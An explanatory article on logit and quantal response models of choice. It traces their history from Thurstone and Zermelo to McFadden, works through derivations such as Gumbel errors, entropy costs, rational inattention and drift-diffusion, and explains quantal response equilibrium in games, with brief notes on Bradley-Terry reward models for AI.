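# Quantal Response and Logit Models of Human Choice, from Games to AI Reward Models

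## Choice probabilities and the logit rule

Quantal response models, of which logit models are the most common kind, give the probability that a person will choose each option, whereas the textbook account of rational decision predicts a single choice. In a logit model, every option has some chance of being chosen, and that chance rises smoothly with the option's value to the person. Economists use such models to forecast demand, and game theorists use them to describe players who make mistakes. AI developers use the two-option version, the Bradley-Terry model, to convert people's comparisons of AI outputs into scores that guide training.

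A person asked the same question twice may change their answer, and this happens more often when the options are close in value. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues measured this in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (2025) with 103 students in Zurich. The students chose between two lotteries (gambles with stated prizes and odds) in each of 37 pairs, and saw each pair four times, scattered among other questions. All but three students changed their answer on at least one pair. The average student gave mixed answers on about half of the pairs that an earlier experiment had classed as hard, where the two lotteries were worth nearly the same, and on 1.5% of the easy pairs, where one lottery was worth far more.

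Researchers disagree about why people change their answers when a question is repeated. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, found that 90% of participants did so when the repeats were far apart. But 71% still did so when the same question came three times in a row and the instructions had announced the repetition. Most of those who switched later said they had done it deliberately, often to hedge. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested that explanation by letting students choose a mix of the two lotteries. Students chose a genuine mix in 945 cases, but the mix matched the split in their own four earlier answers in only 15% of them. Students who had privately rolled dice to carry out the mix would have matched the split exactly about 40% of the time, so error is the likelier source of most switching between widely spaced repeats. The logit rule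 can describe the choice frequencies whether people switch deliberately or by error.

### The formula

The logit choice rule needs a utility for each option, meaning a number for how much the person values it, and a precision, λ, which sets how strongly choices respond to differences in utility. Each option gets a weight of exp(λ × its utility). Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the probabilities add up to one. For three options A, B and C with utilities u(A), u(B) and u(C):

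P(A) = exp(λu(A)) / [exp(λu(A)) + exp(λu(B)) + exp(λu(C))]

Further options only add terms to the denominator. Because an exponential is always positive, even a terrible option keeps some small chance. With two options the formula simplifies to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[u(A) − u(B)])) = σ(λ[u(A) − u(B)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If λ × utility is the option's score, this is the Bradley-Terry model: A beats B with probability σ(score of A − score of B). Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, also give the older ratio form, in which every item has a positive strength and A wins with probability (strength of A) / (strength of A + strength of B). The strength is just the exponential of the score.

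Suppose options A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0, and λ = 1. The weights are exp(2) = 7.39, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(0) = 1, which sum to 11.11, so the person picks A about 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. The person picks A with probability σ(1) = 0.73 if the only alternative is B, and σ(2) = 0.88 if the only alternative is C. Changing λ while keeping the utilities fixed gives the following.

| λ | A (utility 2) | B (utility 1) | C (utility 0) | A over B, as a pair |
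|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | under 0.001 | 0.99 |

At λ = 0 utility has no influence and the person chooses at random. As λ grows, the best option takes almost everything, and in the limit the rule turns into the errorless maximiser of traditional economics. (Options that tie for best split the choices equally, however large λ is.)

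### Shifts and scales

Adding 100 to every utility in the example leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because each weight is multiplied by the same factor, exp(100λ), which cancels when we divide by the sum. Only differences in utility affect the probabilities. We therefore can't infer from C's utility of 0 whether C is good or bad in itself, since the choices would look the same whether all three options were delightful or dreadful.

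Multiplying every utility by the same number does change the choice probabilities. Doubling the utilities to 4, 2 and 0 moves the shares from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. These match the λ = 2 row of the table because λ and utility enter the formula only as a product. For the same reason, a person with utilities 2, 1 and 0 and a precision of 1 has the same choice probabilities as someone who cares twice as much about everything but chooses half as carefully, with utilities 4, 2 and 0 and a precision of 0.5, so we could not tell them apart from choice data alone, however much we had.

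Researchers therefore have to fix the zero and the unit of utility by convention. Users of the Bradley-Terry model usually absorb λ into the scores and set one score, or the average score, to zero. In experiments with money, researchers can assume that utility equals the amount won and then estimate λ separately. The estimate still depends on the currency unit. A λ of 0.5 with winnings measured in dollars becomes 0.005 with winnings measured in cents, so comparing precisions across experiments is not very meaningful unless they are converted to the same unit.

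### From handwriting to commuter trains

Several people arrived at versions of this model while trying to measure different things. The psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted scales for qualities that no instrument can measure. His examples in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) include shades of grey, weights, handwriting specimens, children's drawings and opinions on public disputes. He later applied the method to the seriousness of offences, as *The Measurement of Value* recounts. He had noticed that an observer "gives different comparative judgments on successive occasions about the same pair". He explained this by proposing that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer reports whichever specimen seems better at that moment. Economists trace random utility models back to this idea. In these models, a random term is added to the utility of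 each option, and the person picks the option with the highest total.

Thurstone assumed that the fluctuations follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. His model therefore converts utility differences into choice probabilities with the normal distribution function, or probit, while the logit rule uses the logistic function. Statisticians call increasing functions like these link functions. The two have nearly the same shape, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models are usually very similar.

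The logistic version first appeared in chess. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate players in tournaments where some pairs meet more often than others, and he asserted the ratio form without deriving it. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* dates the paper to that year, though many later authors cite it as 1929. Zermelo tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924. Little work followed for about 25 years. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, apparently unaware of Zermelo, published the same model as a way to compare experimental treatments. They recommended working with the logarithms of the strengths, which "occur on a linear scale" (quoted in *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*). Arpad Elo's chess ratings, which the World Chess Federation adopted in the early 1970s, rest on the same basis.

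In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce, seeking a general theory of choice, extended the model from pairs to any number of options. He started from an axiom about how choice probabilities in a large set relate to those in a smaller one. The axiom includes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds between two options do not change when other options are added or removed. The economist Daniel McFadden, in work published in 1974, studied how many commuters would drive and how many would take the bus or train. He made utility depend on measurable factors such as travel time and cost, so he could forecast how people's choices would change if those factors did.

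McFadden also interpreted the randomness differently. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), Thurstone and Luce treated the individual's choice itself as random, whereas McFadden assumed that each commuter has a definite preference and that the probabilities reflect what the analyst does not know about that commuter. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, observed that the two interpretations are formally equivalent, since one person who draws a new utility function at each choice produces the same probabilities as an experimenter who draws a new person from a varied population.

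Because of this equivalence, one answer from each of many people cannot show whether everyone wavers or people firmly disagree. Thurstone was already uneasy about this, and thought it fairly safe to pool a group's judgements so long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the specimens.

### Payoffs and Nash equilibrium

In a game, the value of an option depends on what someone else does. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. If the coins match, the first player wins a dollar from the second, and if they differ, the second wins a dollar from the first. A player's payoff is the amount they gain or lose, here +1 or −1. A player can show heads every time or follow a mixed strategy, which is a set of probabilities over the available actions, such as 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails.

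A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in which both players show a fixed side, because the loser would always want to switch. Its only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, with each player showing heads with probability one half. Against an opponent who does that, heads and tails each earn zero on average, so neither player can gain by changing.

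Nash equilibrium assumes that players respond fully to any advantage, however small. Suppose the second player shows heads 51% of the time. Heads is then worth 2 cents on average to the first player and tails −2 cents, so an errorless player should always show heads. Under the logit rule with λ = 1 per dollar, the same player would show heads with probability σ(0.04), or about 51%. Even at λ = 50 per dollar, the probability is only 88%. Quantal response equilibrium builds this gradual response into the analysis of games.

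### Fitting the model and testing it

Researchers usually estimate the scores by maximum likelihood, which selects the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. If a person picks A over B in 73 of 100 trials, the estimated probability is 0.73, and inverting the logistic function gives a score difference of about 1. Zermelo fitted his chess ratings this way when the method was still new, and he had to work around the problem of players who had won every game. Raising such a player's rating always makes the results slightly more probable, so the estimate increases without limit. The ratings are finite only if, however one divides the players into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other.

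A model's close fit to the data used to estimate it is weak evidence for the model, because fitting adjusts the parameters to that data, including its noise. Predicting choices left out of the fitting is a stricter test. For example, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that A beats C 88% of the time, which an experimenter can check by observing choices between A and C.

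Estimating utilities from separate choices matters even more when testing whether people switch more often between options of similar value. A random utility model assumes that errors are more common when utilities are close, so utilities fitted to a set of choices will tend to show that pattern in those same choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues avoided this circularity by estimating each student's utilities from 20 separate lottery pairs. Across the 37 repeated pairs, choices were still more consistent when the estimated utility gap was larger (rank correlation 0.71).

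In the early 1970s, McFadden gave the logit model a harder test by forecasting the use of BART, an electric rail system still being built in the San Francisco area. His team surveyed commuters before the service began. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. The logit model's forecast was 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden later admitted in Access Magazine that his team had been partly right for the wrong reasons. They had overestimated how far people would walk to a station, which would push the BART forecast up, and how many would keep taking the bus, which would push it down, so some of the accuracy was probably luck.

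## Why choice noise might take the logit form

A logit model can forecast choices well even if researchers are wrong about why those choices vary. Theorists have derived the logit formula from at least five starting points. Depending on the account, the noise is a passing fluctuation in taste, a slip that would take effort to prevent, something the person did not bother to find out, or randomness in how evidence builds up in the brain. Luce's account proposes no mechanism. The accounts make different predictions about what happens when the stakes rise, time runs short or a new option appears.

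### Random utility with Gumbel errors

In a random utility model, the choice probabilities depend on how the random errors are distributed. The logit rule follows if the errors are independent and each has a Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of an error below x is exp(−exp(−λx)). The density of this distribution looks like a bell curve with a longer right tail. Its standard deviation is about 1.28/λ, so a higher precision λ means smaller errors.

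A short proof appears in Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. Take λ = 1. A Gumbel error is the same thing as −log Y, where Y is an exponential waiting time, the kind that describes how long a radioactive atom takes to decay. The total of utility and error for option A is then

u(A) − log Y = log[exp(u(A)) / Y]

so the option with the highest total is the one with the smallest value of Y / exp(u). That quantity is itself an exponential waiting time, for an event that happens at rate exp(u). It is as if each option had an alarm clock that rings at random, and the person took whichever option rang first. Clocks of this kind ring first in proportion to their rates, so A wins with probability exp(u(A)) divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the logit rule.

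Yellott also asked whether any error distribution other than the Gumbel could produce Luce's rule. Some can if people choose only between pairs, because the rule then requires only that the difference between the two errors follow the logistic distribution. The known example is complicated, and Yellott thought no one would want to base a theory of choice on it. Once people also choose from sets of three, only the Gumbel distribution gives Luce's rule. This result assumes that the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every option. If a person's mood adds the same random amount to every option, that amount cancels out of every comparison, so choice data cannot reveal its distribution.

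It is less clear why anyone's errors should be Gumbel. The economists Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), complained that this assumption had no clear economic or psychological justification. Yellott had offered one possible reason. Suppose someone chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then chooses one drink from a table with ten identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same both times. Among models with independent, identically distributed errors, only the Gumbel version guarantees this for any number of servings, because the largest of ten Gumbel errors has the same distribution as a single one, shifted upwards. With normal errors, the chance of choosing the favourite drink would slowly rise as the number of servings grew. But the argument assumes that every cup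 of coffee has its own independent error, which is hard to believe when the cups are identical.

### Luce's choice axiom

Luce put a condition directly on the choice probabilities. A choice from a large set should split into two steps, landing in some smaller set and then choosing within it as if nothing else had been on offer:

P(A from A, B, C) = P(A or B from A, B, C) × P(A from A, B)

For instance, with utilities 2, 1 and 0 and λ = 1, A's share of the full set (0.67) equals the combined share of A and B (0.91) times A's chance against B alone (0.73). Dividing by the combined share gives A's chance against B alone as a ratio of shares in the full set. These shares therefore work as strengths, and the probability of choosing any option from any subset is its strength divided by the subset's total strength. Defining utility as the logarithm of strength, divided by λ, gives the logit rule.

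At this stage the exponential is only a relabelling, since any positive number is the exponential of something. It restricts behavior only when researchers measure utility separately, for example in dollars. A rule in which strength equals the dollar amount also satisfies Luce's axiom. Under that rule, people pick $2 over $1 two thirds of the time but $102 over $101 only 50.2% of the time, whereas the logit rule with λ = 1 per dollar gives 73% for both. *The axiomatic foundation of logit* (Breitmoser, 2018) rules out such alternatives by adding conditions, including that relative choice probabilities stay the same when every utility rises by the same amount. If strength is a function f of utility, then f(u + c)/f(w + c) must equal f(u)/f(w) for every c, and the only continuous functions that satisfy this are exponentials.

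Gumbel errors and Luce's axiom predict the same choices when people pick the best option, but they can conflict when people pick the worst. If Luce's rule then holds with the utilities reversed, as seems natural, people in the example pick C as the worst 67% of the time, B 24% and A 9%. If they instead draw Gumbel errors and pick the option with the lowest sum of utility and error, they pick C 70% of the time, B 24% and A 5%. The predictions differ because the Gumbel distribution is asymmetric. Yellott pointed out that they agree again if the instruction to pick the worst reverses the person's utilities but not the errors.

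### Effort, entropy and defaults

Mattsson and Weibull (2002), in *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality*, assumed that a person knows what they want but has to make an effort to carry it out. The person accepts some mistakes because preventing them all would cost too much. In the simplest version, they choose the probabilities p themselves, to maximise expected utility plus a bonus for randomness:

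Σ p(i)u(i) + (1/λ)H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

H is entropy, which is zero when one option is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The probabilities must add up to one, so we attach a multiplier μ to that constraint and form the Lagrangian:

L = Σ p(i)u(i) − (1/λ) Σ p(i) log p(i) − μ[Σ p(i) − 1]

Setting the derivative with respect to p(i) to zero gives

u(i) − (1/λ)[log p(i) + 1] − μ = 0

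and hence log p(i) = λu(i) − 1 − λμ. The last two terms are the same for every option, so p(i) is proportional to exp(λu(i)), and making the probabilities add up to one gives the logit rule, which computer scientists call softmax. The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum.

People often have a habit or a default, and effort may go into departing from it. Let q(i) be the probability of choosing option i with no effort at all. The cost is now (1/λ) Σ p(i) log[p(i)/q(i)], where the sum is the relative entropy, or KL divergence, between p and q. The same steps lead to log p(i) = log q(i) + λu(i) + a constant, so that

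p(i) = q(i) exp(λu(i)) / Σ q(j) exp(λu(j))

If all the default probabilities are equal, they cancel and the plain logit rule returns. Otherwise they can outweigh the utilities. For example, someone with utilities 2, 1 and 0 and default probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 chooses the worst option, C, 44% of the time at λ = 1, and the best only 41%. At λ = 2 the best option's share rises to 78%. The same formula describes the best policy for an AI system that gets a score for its outputs but is penalised for moving away from its starting behaviour.

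The result depends on measuring effort by relative entropy, and a different cost function would generally give a different curve. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, derives this measure from two assumptions. The first is that an option's contribution to the total effort depends only on the factor by which its share changes. The second is that raising A's share from a default of 10% to 20% and then to 40% takes the same effort as raising it straight to 40%. The effort for a factor r plus the effort for a factor s must then equal the effort for rs, so effort must be a multiple of the logarithm of the factor. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) derives relative entropy from a similar condition, that solving a problem in stages takes the same effort as solving it at once. This is a strong assumption about mental effort. It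 fails, for example, if a person needs a few minutes to start concentrating but can then be accurate with little effort.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, interpret the cost as that of computation and borrow the mathematics from physics, where energy and entropy trade off in the same way. They attribute the noise to stopping before the calculation is complete, whereas Mattsson and Weibull attribute it to imperfect execution.

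### Rational inattention

In Matějka and McKay's model, a person doesn't know the payoffs but has prior beliefs about them. They can investigate in any way they like before choosing, but information is costly. The cost is proportional to mutual information, which measures how much the investigation reduces the person's uncertainty on average. If people learn by asking yes-or-no questions that each cost the same, mutual information is roughly the number of questions they need. Their choices are noisy because they decide not to find out everything about the payoffs.

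The derivation builds on the one for defaults. Call each possible set of true payoffs a state. Let P₀(i) be the overall probability of choosing option i, averaged over all the states the person thinks possible. The mutual information between state and choice equals the average relative entropy between the choice probabilities in each state and P₀. So the person faces the default problem again in every state, with P₀ as the default, and the solution has the same form:

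P(i in a given state) = P₀(i) exp(λv(i)) / Σ P₀(j) exp(λv(j))

Here v(i) is the true payoff and 1/λ is the unit cost of information. (Matějka and McKay use λ for the cost itself.) The difference is that P₀ is part of the solution. It must equal the average of the choice probabilities it helps to produce, taken over the person's beliefs about the payoffs, so it depends on those beliefs and on λ.

In a simplified version of their travel example, a train has a known payoff of 0.5. A bus has a payoff of 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, and the traveller believes it is fast with probability 0.7. With λ = 4, solving for P₀ gives an overall bus share of 76%. The traveller takes the bus 96% of the time when it is fast and 30% when it is slow, compared with 88% and 12% under the plain logit rule. If λ falls below about 1.7, checking is no longer worthwhile and the traveller always takes the bus,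 which never happens under the plain logit rule at a finite λ.

The plain rule applies again when the options look interchangeable beforehand, because every P₀(i) is then the same. If someone faces three identical closed boxes, for example, the details of their prior beliefs don't matter as long as those beliefs treat the boxes alike.

Engh connects this model to the one with a fixed default by separating learning what the options are from learning which one suits the circumstances. Engh's model multiplies the exponential of λ × utility by φ^η × P₀^(1−η), where φ measures how often the person comes across the option, for example through shelf space or search ranking. Setting η = 1 gives the fixed-default rule, and η = 0 gives rational inattention. In Matějka and McKay's model, people never pick an option they know to be worse than another in every state, but in Engh's model such options keep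 some share when η is above zero, because people may not recognise them.

### Evidence accumulation

Psychologists also model a choice between two options as a process that takes time. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence starts at zero and moves randomly, with an average drift towards the better option. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches an upper bound a, and B when it reaches −a. If d is the utility difference u(A) − u(B), the evidence after time t is d × t + B(t), where the noise B(t) is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, with variance t.

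The choice probability comes from a quantity whose average never changes. If E is the current evidence, the expected value of exp(−2dE) stays at its starting value of 1, because the drift and the randomness exactly offset each other. When the process stops, E is either a or −a, so

P(A) exp(−2ad) + [1 − P(A)] exp(2ad) = 1

and solving for P(A) gives a logistic curve with precision 2a:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ad)) = σ(2ad)

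Decision time follows from the average stopping point. On average the evidence ends at a[2P(A) − 1], which equals a × tanh(ad), where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. Evidence drifts at rate d, so the mean decision time must be this distance divided by d:

mean decision time = (a/d) tanh(ad), or a² when d = 0

| Bound a | Utility difference d | P(A) | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
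| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 3.05 |

People decide faster when one option is much better, and a cautious person with distant bounds chooses more consistently but more slowly. Two rows of the table have a choice probability of 0.88. One describes a person with a utility difference of 1 and near bounds, and the other a person with half the utility difference and bounds twice as far away. Their choices alone cannot distinguish them, but the second person takes four times as long to decide on average. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses decision times to help estimate preferences. If we code a choice of A as +1 and B as −1, the mean choice divided by the mean decision time equals d/a. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response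 Time*, note that discarding the times leaves exactly the Bradley-Terry model. In practice, researchers have to subtract the time people spend reading the options and pressing a button.

### Stakes, time pressure and new options

Because the accounts overlap so much, a good fit to choices made in one setting cannot show which mechanism produced them. For example, Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016) proved in *Rational Imprecision* that an entropy-cost model is equivalent to a model of noisy value signals in the brain and to a set of conditions on choice probabilities. Experiments that change the setting are more informative about the mechanism.

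These explanations make different predictions about what happens when every payoff doubles. If the Gumbel errors or the unit cost of effort stay the same size, choices sharpen as though λ had doubled. Luce's axiom alone makes no prediction, but if an option's strength equals its dollar payoff, the choice probabilities stay the same. Under rational inattention, the effect can be abrupt. At λ = 1.5 the traveller in the example always takes the bus, but with doubled payoffs it becomes worth checking whether the bus is slow, and they take a slow bus only half the time. That assumes people can get more information at the same unit cost. If they have a fixed capacity and already use all of it, doubling the payoffs doesn't change their choices. In the drift-diffusion model, higher stakes could make people more accurate by speeding up the drift, which also makes decisions faster, or by moving the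 bounds outwards, which makes decisions slower.

The accounts also differ in how they treat time pressure. Random utility and Luce's axiom do not model decision time, so a researcher can only estimate a new λ for hurried choices. If pressure makes thinking harder, the effort-cost model predicts that people move back towards their default, and rational inattention predicts that they move towards whatever looked best beforehand. In the drift-diffusion model with symmetric bounds, haste brings the bounds closer together and moves choices towards 50–50. An experimenter can tell these predictions apart only if people do not regard the options as interchangeable at the start. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that an even split is also ambiguous, because the two options may be close in value or a large difference between them may be hard to see.

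Under the plain logit rule, a new option takes share from the existing options in proportion to their shares, which is the IIA property. Unequal defaults, which *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) presents as a way to avoid IIA, do so only if the new option changes the ratio between the existing defaults. Rational inattention departs further from IIA because a new option can change what is worth learning. It lets people ignore exact duplicates, and a new option can even make an old one more popular, which no random utility model allows. In Matějka and McKay's example, one option pays 0 in a likely state and 1 in an unlikely one, while another always pays 0.5. The person takes the safe option without checking which state holds. Adding a gamble that pays a large amount in the likely state and loses as much in the unlikely one makes it worth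 checking, and a person who learns that the unlikely state holds has a reason to pick the option that pays 1, which they had been ignoring. The drift-diffusion formula covers only two options, so it can't predict the effect of adding a third.

The accounts also imply different levels of well-being for the chooser, even when every choice probability is the same. Take utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with λ = 1. If the noise is a real fluctuation in taste that averages zero, the person usually gets what they want at that moment, and the three options together are worth 2.41 to them. If the noise is pure error, they get an average of 1.58. If they also had to make an effort to do better than an even three-way split, the net value is 1.31. Adding identical options raises the first figure without limit, because each one brings another chance of a high draw. In the working-paper version of their article,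 *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (2000), Mattsson and Weibull note that their approach adjusts for the number of options. With that adjustment, ten identical options are worth no more than one.

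## Quantal response equilibrium and how it is computed

When someone decides alone, the utilities in the logit rule are settled before they choose. In a game, a player's expected payoffs depend on what the others do, mistakes included, and the others' mistakes depend on their own expected payoffs. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed quantal response equilibrium (QRE) to deal with this circularity. ("Normal form" means that a table lists the payoffs for every combination of actions, as if everyone moved at once.)

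### Definition and existence

Let p stand for the full list of choice probabilities, one for each action of each player. Given p, we can work out u(i, j), the payoff that player i expects from action j when the others play as p describes. A logit QRE is a list p that the logit rule returns unchanged:

p(i, j) = exp(λu(i, j)) / Σ exp(λu(i, k)), for every player i and action j

The sum runs over all of player i's actions k. The formula is the same as for a single person, except that the utilities on the right now depend on p, so we can't calculate p directly from it. A p that satisfies the equation is called a fixed point.

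McKelvey and Palfrey proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one quantal response equilibrium. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) explains that the proof relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If a continuous function maps a closed, bounded, convex set into itself, it maps at least one point to itself. With two players and two actions each, the set is a square, with one player's probability on each axis, and the logit rule maps every point of the square to a point in the same square. The rule is continuous because small changes in beliefs produce small changes in responses, so the theorem applies. The proof uses no other property of the logit formula, so it also works for probit and other continuous link functions.

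### One game in full

The economist Jack Ochs ran an experiment with the following game, a version of matching pennies with one enlarged prize. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let T be the probability that Row plays Top and L the probability that Column plays Left. Row expects 4L from Top and 1 − L from Bottom, a difference of 5L − 1. Column expects 1 − T from Left and T from Right, a difference of 1 − 2T.

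In the Nash equilibrium both differences must be zero. If Row strictly preferred Top, for example, Row would always play it, Column would answer with Right, and Row would then want Bottom. So L = 0.2 and T = 0.5.

In a logit QRE, each difference goes through the logistic function:

T = σ(λ(5L − 1)) and L = σ(λ(1 − 2T))

The simplest way to look for a solution is to guess L, compute Row's response, compute Column's response to that, and repeat. Starting from L = 0.5 with λ = 1, we get σ(1.5) = 0.82 for Top, then σ(1 − 1.64) = 0.35 for Left.

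| Round | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Limit | 0.72 | 0.39 |

At the limit, Row expects 1.56 from Top and 0.61 from Bottom, but still plays Bottom 28% of the time. Column expects 0.72 from Right and 0.28 from Left, but still plays Left 39% of the time. Neither player's probabilities would change if they learned the other's probabilities.

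The same procedure fails at λ = 2. A QRE exists, with Top at 0.72 and Left at 0.29, but the updates end up alternating between about 0.99 and 0.32 for Top. A small error in L changes T by 5λT(1 − T) times as much, and a small error in T changes L by −2λL(1 − L) times as much. Near the QRE, a full round therefore multiplies the error by about −0.48 when λ = 1, so it shrinks, and by about −1.68 when λ = 2, so it grows and the updates don't settle at the QRE.

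### The own-payoff effect

Suppose Row's large prize rises from 4 to 9. In the Nash equilibrium, Row still plays Top exactly half the time, because Row's probabilities have to make Column indifferent and Column's payoffs haven't changed. Only Column's behavior changes, with Left falling from 20% to 10%. In the logit QRE at λ = 1, Row plays Top 89% of the time instead of 72%, and Left falls from 39% to 31%. Economists call a player's response to their own prize the own-payoff effect.

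In the original game, Row must play Top more than half the time at every positive, finite λ. If Row played Top half the time or less, Left would be at least as good as Right for Column, so Column would play Left at least half the time. Top would then be worth at least 2 to Row and Bottom at most 0.5, so Row would play Top more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption.

| λ | Top | Left |
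|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Nash | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The share of Top peaks at about 73%, near λ = 1.4, and then falls. When λ is small, Row barely responds to the prize. When λ is large, Column reacts so strongly to any excess of Top that the share of Left falls almost to 20%, where Row has almost nothing to gain from playing Top. The own-payoff effect is therefore largest at moderate values of λ, and a researcher who sees Row playing Top 60% of the time can't tell from that alone whether λ is low or high. The share of Left distinguishes the two cases, because it falls steadily as λ rises.

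### As the noise vanishes

McKelvey and Palfrey also proved that if the QREs converge as λ grows without limit, their limit is a Nash equilibrium. This is because the odds of choosing a worse action over a better one are exp(−λ × the payoff gap). If the gap doesn't shrink to zero, these odds approach zero as λ grows, so players choose only best responses in the limit.

The converse is false, because some Nash equilibria are not approached by any QREs as λ grows. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both get 1 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching alone. But in a QRE each player sometimes picks A, which makes A worth more than B to the other, so at any λ above zero both pick A more than half the time. The QREs therefore never come near the equilibrium in which both play B.

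Many games have several Nash equilibria that noisy play can approach. In a stag hunt, for example, two hunters each decide whether to go after a stag, which pays 4 if both do and nothing if only one does, or a hare, which pays 1 for certain. If P is the probability that each hunts the stag, a logit QRE satisfies

P = σ(λ(4P − 1))

This equation has one solution when λ is below about 3.6. At λ = 5 it has three, in which the players hunt the stag about 0.8%, 17% and nearly 100% of the time. As λ grows, these solutions approach the game's three Nash equilibria: neither player hunts the stag, each hunts it with probability one quarter, or both always hunt it.

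McKelvey and Palfrey proposed choosing among the equilibria by starting from λ = 0, where everyone picks at random and there is only one QRE. Gradually raising λ traces out a curve, the principal branch, which leads to a single Nash equilibrium for all but exceptional payoffs. In the stag hunt, the stag is worth 2 on average against an opponent who picks at random, and the hare is worth 1, so the branch leads to both players hunting the stag. If a hare were worth 3 instead, the branch would lead to both hunting hares, even though both would still do better if they hunted the stag together. Turocy (2005), in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, connected this with an older criterion called risk dominance. In a symmetric game like this one, risk dominance favours the action that does best against an opponent who picks at random.

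The principal branch may not reliably predict which equilibrium people will reach. It is a mathematical path between equilibria at different levels of precision, and real players needn't start at λ = 0 and become more precise together. Still, the selected equilibrium doesn't always depend on the exact logit formula. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* (Friedman and Mauersberger, 2022) gives conditions on the payoffs of two-by-two coordination games under which a wide class of noise curves selects the same Nash equilibrium.

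A game with a unique Nash equilibrium can have several QREs. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) shows this for games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is always the better choice but logit players can have several equilibria at the same finite λ. A researcher who reports a value of λ for such a game therefore also has to say which equilibrium they mean.

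### Following the branch

Most software follows the principal branch from its known starting point because fixed-point iteration, or repeated guessing, can fail. *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) notes that iteration could be used when λ is small enough, but confirms that it need not converge in general. *Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016) is therefore a little strong in calling iteration, and other methods that some people try at separate values of λ, "wrong".

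The standard method alternates two kinds of step. A predictor step moves along the tangent to the curve, and a corrector step then uses Newton's method to return to the curve itself. Take the game with the enlarged prize. At λ = 0, both players randomise equally, and differentiating the two logit equations gives

dT/dλ = 0.25 × (5 × 0.5 − 1) = 0.375 and dL/dλ = 0.25 × (1 − 2 × 0.5) = 0

A step to λ = 0.5 therefore predicts Top at 0.69 and Left at 0.50. These values don't quite satisfy the equations, and correcting them (with λ held at 0.5 for simplicity) gives 0.66 and 0.46. The program computes a new tangent there and repeats. If the corrector needs many rounds, the last step was too long and the program shortens the next one. *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium* gives code for the method. It uses the logarithms of the probabilities, because a step in the probabilities can give values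 below zero or above one.

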